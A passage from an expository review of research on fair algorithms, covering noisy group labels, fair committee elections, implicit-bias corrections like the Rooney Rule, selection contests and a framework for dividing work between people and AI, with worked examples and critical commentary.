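A toolkit also makes it easier to use a method without considering where the data came from or what people will do with the answers. Andrew Selbst and colleagues raised this objection to research on fair algorithms in general, arguing that its abstractions can leave out the social setting. For example, a risk score might have the same false positive rate for two groups and still lead to unequal sentences, because judges follow it more often for one group than for the other. No theorem about the classifier can rule this out, because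 the model doesn't include the judges. A bigger model could, but someone would first have to notice that they matter. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute supports a more modest role for technical methods, as a way to measure social problems and show where they are worst.

### Missing and wrong group labels

All the methods so far require data on who belongs to which group. These records may be wrong or incomplete, and US law bars lenders from using some of this information directly for most loans other than mortgages. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case in which some group labels are wrong but the error rates are known.

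Suppose a lender approves 200 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, so the ratio of their approval rates is 0.5. Its records list 30% of the women as men and 10% of the men as women. The records therefore show 800 women, of whom 180 got loans, and 1,200 men, of whom 420 did. The apparent approval rates are 22.5% and 35%, a ratio of 0.64, so the errors make the inequality look smaller than it is. A classifier could meet a fairness limit in these records but violate it in reality.

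If we know the error rates, we can correct the totals without finding out which labels are wrong. The 180 approved people labelled as women are 70% of the approved women plus 10% of the approved men, and the 420 labelled as men are the remaining 30% and 90%. Solving these two equations gives 200 women and 400 men. Celis and colleagues write their fairness constraints using such corrected totals. They proved that, with enough data, the resulting classifier is very likely to be at least as accurate on that data as the best classifier that is really fair, and to miss the required ratio by only a small margin.

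The method needs each group's error rate to be below one half, and the amount of data required rises steeply as the rates approach that limit. With the error rates in the example, the guarantee requires roughly 3 times as much data as with perfect labels. If both error rates were 45%, it would require roughly 100 times as much as with perfect labels.

In an experiment on the Adult data with the same error rates, a classifier with no fairness limit had an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 0.31 between the "yes" rates for women and men. An ordinary limit that treated the wrong labels as correct raised the average ratio to 0.68, and the corrected limit raised it to 0.85. Accuracy fell to 76% in both cases, which is no better than always answering "no".

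The COMPAS test had three racial groups. A loose limit raised the lowest ratio from 0.66 to 0.73 and lowered accuracy from 67% to 66%. A strict limit raised the ratio to 0.91, but accuracy fell to 55%, compared with about 53% for always predicting the more common outcome.

These results are a good answer to the objection that labels may be wrong, if someone can estimate the error rates, for example by checking a small sample. Errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee in proportion to their size. Vishnoi later worked on errors that an adversary chooses, and on rankings with wrong labels. These corrections do not help when there are no labels. Celis and Keswani, working without Vishnoi, studied that case for image collections in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019).

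None of this determines which groups the labels should describe. The COMPAS test put everyone who was neither African-American nor Caucasian into one group called "Other". An algorithm could meet a limit for that group even if one of the smaller groups within it fared badly. Celis and colleagues say that cleaning such data involves difficult and political decisions.

### Elections, and who sets the limits

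Choosing a committee is similar to choosing search results, except that order does not matter and the values come from votes. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, studied elections in which each group has a minimum and maximum number of seats. They allow any committee score with diminishing returns, meaning a new member adds less when the committee already has similar members. One example is the number of voters who have at least one of their favourite candidates on the committee.

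Finding the committee with the highest score of this kind is NP-hard even without limits. The best efficient algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e of the highest score, or about 63%, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues proved that if each candidate belongs to only one group, an efficient algorithm can still guarantee the same fraction of the best score the limits allow, though that score may be lower than the best score without limits.

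Their algorithm first solves a relaxation in which a committee can include fractions of candidates, then rounds the fractions to whole candidates. With three or more groups per candidate, it is again NP-hard to tell whether any committee meets the limits. If one does, the algorithm still comes close to 63% but may break the limits slightly.

The theorems hold for whatever limits the user chooses, and that choice is political. Suppose two groups, one of 900 voters and one of 100, share 20 seats. Proportional representation gives them 18 seats and 2. Some theorists think small groups should have more than their proportional share, and one proposal is to allocate seats in proportion to the square root of each group's size. The square roots are 30 and 10, so the groups would get 15 seats and 5. The same algorithm can enforce either rule.

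*Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (Evequoz, Rochel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group in Switzerland let voters choose the criteria for representation before voting for candidates, a process called the Representation Pact. A computer then selects the committee with the most votes among those that meet the criteria. This is the same kind of problem as in the 2017 paper, with the simplest possible score, the total number of votes. The organizers used the process in a primary election for 96 representatives. Keswani, a co-author, says the election was in the canton of Valais.

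The A+ Alliance's entry for Vishnoi lists this election among the results of his work, but his link to it is indirect. The case study lists Celis and Keswani as authors, but not him. Appel Citoyen, a nonpartisan group that ran candidates for the assembly that was to write a new constitution for Valais, probably held the primary. According to *Constituent Assembly of Valais*, an encyclopedia article, the group held an online vote and then used an algorithm to balance its lists by gender and region. It won 16 of the 130 seats in November 2018.

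Setting the limits is a political choice, and voters have a better claim to make it than a programmer does. But a majority could still vote for criteria that leave a small minority with no seats, and someone has to decide which criteria to put to the vote.

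## Biased evaluations, and people working with AI

If the utilities are accurate, the fairness constraints in the previous section cannot raise the total utility of the people or items chosen. From 2020, Vishnoi and his co-authors studied the effect of inaccurate utilities. If an evaluator consistently underrates one group, the choice that looks best may not be the best, and a constraint can raise the true total.

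### The Rooney Rule as a correction

The work builds on a model from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018). In the model, a committee chooses finalists for a job from two groups of candidates. It sees the true utility of each candidate in group A, but for group B it sees the true utility multiplied by a factor β below 1. (Kleinberg and Raghavan divide by a number above 1, which is equivalent.) The committee chooses the candidates with the highest observed utility. The Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 for head coaching jobs, requires at least one finalist from the underrepresented group.

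Suppose the committee chooses three finalists. The A candidates are worth 10, 8 and 6, and the B candidates are worth 9, 7 and 5, but the committee sees B candidates at half their value. Without a rule, it chooses the three A candidates, for a total of 24. If a rule requires it to include one B candidate, it chooses those worth 10, 8 and 9, for a total of 27, the highest possible. But if the B candidates were really worth 5, 4 and 3, the same rule would lower the total from 24 to 23. The committee cannot tell from its own scores whether a candidate it rates at 4.5 is really worth 9 or 4.5, so the case for the rule depends on what we assume about the groups.

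The rule changes the outcome only when the committee would otherwise choose nobody from B, and it then swaps the weakest A finalist for the top B candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that true utilities in both groups follow the same power law, in which a few candidates are worth far more than the rest, and they work out exactly when the swap raises the expected total utility in a large pool. With two finalists, groups of equal size and a power law in which a fraction 1/t² of candidates are worth at least t, their formula implies that the rule helps only when β is below about 0.54. If B is instead at most a quarter of the size of A, the rule never helps on average, however strong the bias, because the best of a small group is usually no better than the second best of a much larger one. Adding more finalists can make the rule helpful, and if it already helps, it continues to do so.

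### From shortlists to rankings

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to rankings. They required a minimum number of B candidates in the top k places, for every k. Vishnoi's earlier work on rankings also constrained the top k places for every k, but it took the limits as given, whereas here they sought limits that undo the bias.

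They first proved that for any set of true utilities, some set of minimums makes the biased evaluator produce the truly best ranking, whatever the value of β. This works because the bias shrinks every B candidate's utility by the same factor, so the evaluator still ranks the B candidates correctly among themselves and errs only in how the two groups interleave. If the true order of groups is A, B, A, B, then requiring one B in the top two and two in the top four restores it.

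Setting these minimums requires knowing the pattern of the true ranking, which the evaluator gets wrong. Celis and colleagues therefore assumed that both groups have the same distribution of true utility. For any continuous distribution, the groups are then randomly mixed in the true ranking, so on average B's share of the top k equals its share of all candidates. This suggests a simple rule of requiring at least that share in every top k. They proved that this rule, which can be applied without knowing β, recovers almost all of the lost utility when utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the list is long.

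For example, suppose a firm selects 100 people from two groups of 500, A and B, and sees each B candidate as worth half their true value. More than 100 A candidates are worth over 0.5, and no B candidate appears to be worth more than that, so the firm selects only from A. The people it selects are worth about 0.90 each on average. Under the rule, it takes the top 50 from each group, who are worth about 0.95 each on average. B's share of the places rises from zero to half, while total utility rises by less than 6%. The utility argument holds in this model, but the rule changes who gets a place much more than it changes the quality of those selected.

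Celis and colleagues tested the rule on the 2009 scores of 384,977 candidates in the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) for the IITs. They fitted curves to the men's and women's scores, drew 1,000 applicants at a time, cut the women's scores to a half or a quarter to simulate bias, and ranked the top 100. A well-chosen minimum for women brought the total close to the true best, and any minimum up to the women's share of the pool improved it. With no bias, moderate minimums lowered the total only slightly. Because the bias was simulated, the results do not measure how biased real employers are. The groups' actual scores also differed, averaging about 31 for men and 21 for women.

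The scores could also be biased, for example if girls have had less schooling or less time to study. In 2018 the IITs began adding seats so that women would hold at least 14% of places in each subject. Celis and colleagues rescaled the women's scores so that their average matched the men's, and treated the result as true utility. Requiring any share of women between 11% and 19.4% then raised the average utility of those admitted, with the largest gain at 15%. These figures depend on the rescaling. If the original scores are accurate, admitting more women this way lowers the average, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge.

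An employer could instead ask interviewers for scores and divide those of B candidates by β. But it would have to know β, and an openly prejudiced interviewer could defeat the correction by giving them extremely low scores. A minimum avoids both problems, but a prejudiced manager can still interview B candidates and reject them all.

Later papers relaxed parts of the model. In the 2020 paper, the factors multiply for someone who belongs to two underrated groups, so 0.8 and 0.8 become 0.64. Separate minimums for women and for a lower caste can then fail lower-caste women, because upper-caste women and lower-caste men may meet both minimums. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for constraints on the intersections of groups. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated selections, where a panel's bias may change as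 it learns the true utility of the candidates it chose.

### When candidates expect less from success

In all these models, the candidates' utilities are fixed and the evaluator misjudges them. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how hard candidates try when the evaluator measures merit perfectly and ignores group membership, but one group expects to gain less from being selected. For example, women might expect lower pay after the same degree.

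The model is a contest in which many candidates compete for places, with room for a fraction c of them. Each candidate knows what a place is worth to them and chooses how much effort to make. Winners gain the value of the place minus their effort, and losers lose the effort they made. The disadvantaged group's values follow the same distribution as the other group's, multiplied by a factor ρ of at most 1.

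Celis and colleagues proved that as the number of candidates grows, the equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody can improve on alone) approaches a simple form with a single threshold, t. Only a fraction c of all candidates value a place at more than t. Assuming that candidates start with no ability, this fraction make an effort of exactly t, and everyone else makes none. Any effort beyond t would be wasted, and anyone who values the place at less than t would lose by matching it. Both groups face the same threshold because otherwise people in the group with the higher one could cut their effort to just above the lower one and still win.

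If values in the advantaged group are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and both groups compete, the ratio of the two selection rates is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − ρ) / (α(1 − ρ) + cρ),

where α is the disadvantaged group's share of candidates. Suppose the groups are equal in size and a tenth of candidates can win. If ρ is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.85. About 14.7% of the advantaged group and 5.3% of the other exceed it, for a ratio of 0.36. A 10% difference in expected reward has become a 64% difference in selection rates. If ρ is 0.8 or less, nobody in the disadvantaged group competes at all.

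The scores here are already accurate, so correcting them for bias would not help. Celis and colleagues compare two main remedies. One raises ρ, for example through childcare or mentoring that makes success worth more to the disadvantaged group. The other increases the number of places. When ρ is 0.8 and a tenth of candidates are selected, meeting the 80% rule requires raising ρ to about 0.976 or selecting half of all candidates.

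They also consider changing the contest by giving one group a head start or by selecting the same fraction of each group separately. Separate selection makes the ratio 1 by design. It also lowers the bar for the disadvantaged group, so more of its members compete. In the example with ρ at 0.9, the thresholds become 0.9 and 0.81, and the winners' average effort is 0.855, slightly more than the 0.853 in the open contest. In this case, a quota does not lower the standard of those selected, although the two groups face different thresholds.

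The case study uses JEE Advanced 2024, the exam for entry to the IITs.

| Group | Candidates | Qualified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 139,180 | 40,284 | 28.9% |
| Women | 41,020 | 7,964 | 19.4% |

The ratio of the rates is 0.67, which gives a ρ of about 0.88 when c is 0.268 and α is 0.228. Celis and colleagues interpret this to mean that women value qualifying at about 88% of what men do, but they did not ask any candidates how much they valued a place. The calculation attributes the whole gap to expected rewards, so ρ also includes the effects of any differences in schooling, coaching or family support. For some groups, the direction may even be wrong. Celis and colleagues note that people with few other options may value a place in education more than others do, which would make them try harder.

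Under the formula, raising the ratio to 0.8 would require qualifying about 38% of candidates instead of 27%, or raising ρ to about 0.93. Celis and colleagues assigned a cost to each remedy and found that adding places was cheaper for targets up to 0.92, while raising ρ was cheaper beyond that. This ranking depends on costs they chose for illustration. If raising ρ cost three-fifths as much as they assumed, it would be cheaper than adding places even for a target of 0.8. The case study shows how to use the model, but the IITs could not base a policy on it without evidence on what candidates expect and what each remedy costs.

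### Dividing a job between a person and an AI

*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) studies how to combine workers rather than choose among them. The paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, treats a job as a set of tasks that draw on various skills. Each skill has a decision-level part, such as working out why a program fails, and an action-level part, such as writing the fix.

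Each of these subskills has a difficulty from 0 to 1. A human or AI worker has two ability profiles, one for decisions and one for actions, which give the distribution of the worker's performance at each difficulty. In a simple profile, average performance falls linearly as difficulty rises. The error on a subskill is 1 minus the performance, and the job's error combines the errors on all its subskills. The job succeeds if its error is at or below a threshold.

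Suppose a job involves no randomness, its error is the average of one decision error and one action error, and it succeeds if that average is at most 0.25. A person with a decision error of 0.1 and an action error of 0.5 averages 0.3 and fails. An AI with a decision error of 0.5 and an action error of 0.1 also fails. If the person makes the decisions and the AI carries them out, the average is 0.1 and the job succeeds.

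Because performance varies randomly, each worker has a probability of success. In a job with many skills, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the total error stays close to its average. A small improvement in ability that brings this average below the threshold can turn probable failure into probable success. Celis and colleagues proved that the range of ability over which this happens shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of skills, when the job's error is a simple average and luck on each subskill is independent. In one simulation with 20 skills, raising the decision-level ability parameter from 0.492 to 0.513 raised the chance of success from 20% to 80%.

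The same effect explains why combining workers can help so much. In another simulation, two workers with opposite strengths each succeeded 40% of the time, but combining the stronger skills of each always succeeded. This result assumes that the workers can divide every skill cleanly and hand work over without any loss, and that someone knows who is better at what. Overestimating the AI can make the pair perform worse than its better member would alone.

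Misjudging people matters for the same reason. Celis and colleagues applied the factor β from the work on implicit bias to a worker's decision-level ability. In their example of computer programmers, a worker with an ability parameter of at least 0.34 has at least an 80% chance of success, but one who appears to be at 0.25 or below seems to have at most a 60% chance. If abilities are spread evenly and β is 0.5, about 24% of the workers at 0.34 or above appear to be at 0.25 or below.

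The framework also offers an explanation for productivity compression, the finding that AI tools help weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems resolved per hour by 14% overall, and by up to 36% for less skilled agents. Suppose the example above included a second person with the same decision error of 0.1 but an action error of 0.2, who already succeeds alone with an average error of 0.15. If the AI takes over the actions, both people's average error becomes 0.1, and the gap disappears. This mechanism is plausible, but the model concerns whether a job succeeds, while the study measured speed. Celis and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the time each job takes does not change.

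### The test on real data

To apply the framework, Celis and colleagues took the programmer's 18 skills and 17 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. To measure ability, they used BIG-bench Lite, 24 tests for language models that people had also taken. Straight lines fitted to the results gave a performance at difficulty s of 1 − 0.78s for the average person and 1 − 0.92s for the best model, Google's PaLM. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how difficult the tests were and how much of each programming skill was decision rather than action.

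With the job's error threshold at 0.45, the chance of success rose from 20% to 80% as a person's decision-level ability parameter rose from 0.07 to 0.34. The chance rose more gradually when a worker's errors tended to occur together, as they might on a day when the worker was tired. Celis and colleagues then paired the person with an AI whose decisions were no better than the person's and whose action-level performance was the same at every difficulty. When that performance was between 0.78 and 0.82, the pair always succeeded, while each alone succeeded at most 60% of the time.

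But the AI in this pairing was hypothetical. BIG-bench Lite gives one score per test and does not separate decisions from actions, so Celis and colleagues initially used a single fitted line per worker for both. On those lines, the person outperforms PaLM at every difficulty above zero, and the best division of labour assigns all the work to the person. Combining them helps only once the AI is given a strong action-level profile, which nobody measured. The test shows that the framework can be applied to real data, but not that people and AI had complementary strengths.

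### Is AI worse at decisions?

The theorems apply to any two workers, no matter which is better at each part of the job. But Celis and colleagues' conclusion that AI tools "augment, rather than replace, human expertise" depends on people remaining better at some part of it. If the AI's errors in the example fell to 0.05 on decisions and 0.1 on actions, it would succeed alone, and adding the person would not improve the result.

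PaLM dates from 2022, and newer evidence is less favourable to the assumption. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came close to measuring decisions separately. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The researchers chose the problems, so the study did not test the model's judgement about which problems are worth studying.

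AI does worse on tests of that judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven leading models were barely better than chance at sorting management research ideas into four levels of quality. Models they trained further on journals' publication decisions did better, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from training. Both studies score models by their agreement with human choices, so a model that judged better than the reviewers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. TasteVal measures how well the experiments work, so it is stronger evidence about the decisions it covers.

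"Decision-level" therefore covers abilities on which AI's performance varies widely, from planning experiments to choosing a topic, so a single profile for all of them can mislead. Celis and colleagues advise organizations to invest in people's decision-level skills. This is good advice where people still decide better than AI, but an employer would have to check whether they do for each kind of decision, and again when a new model comes out.
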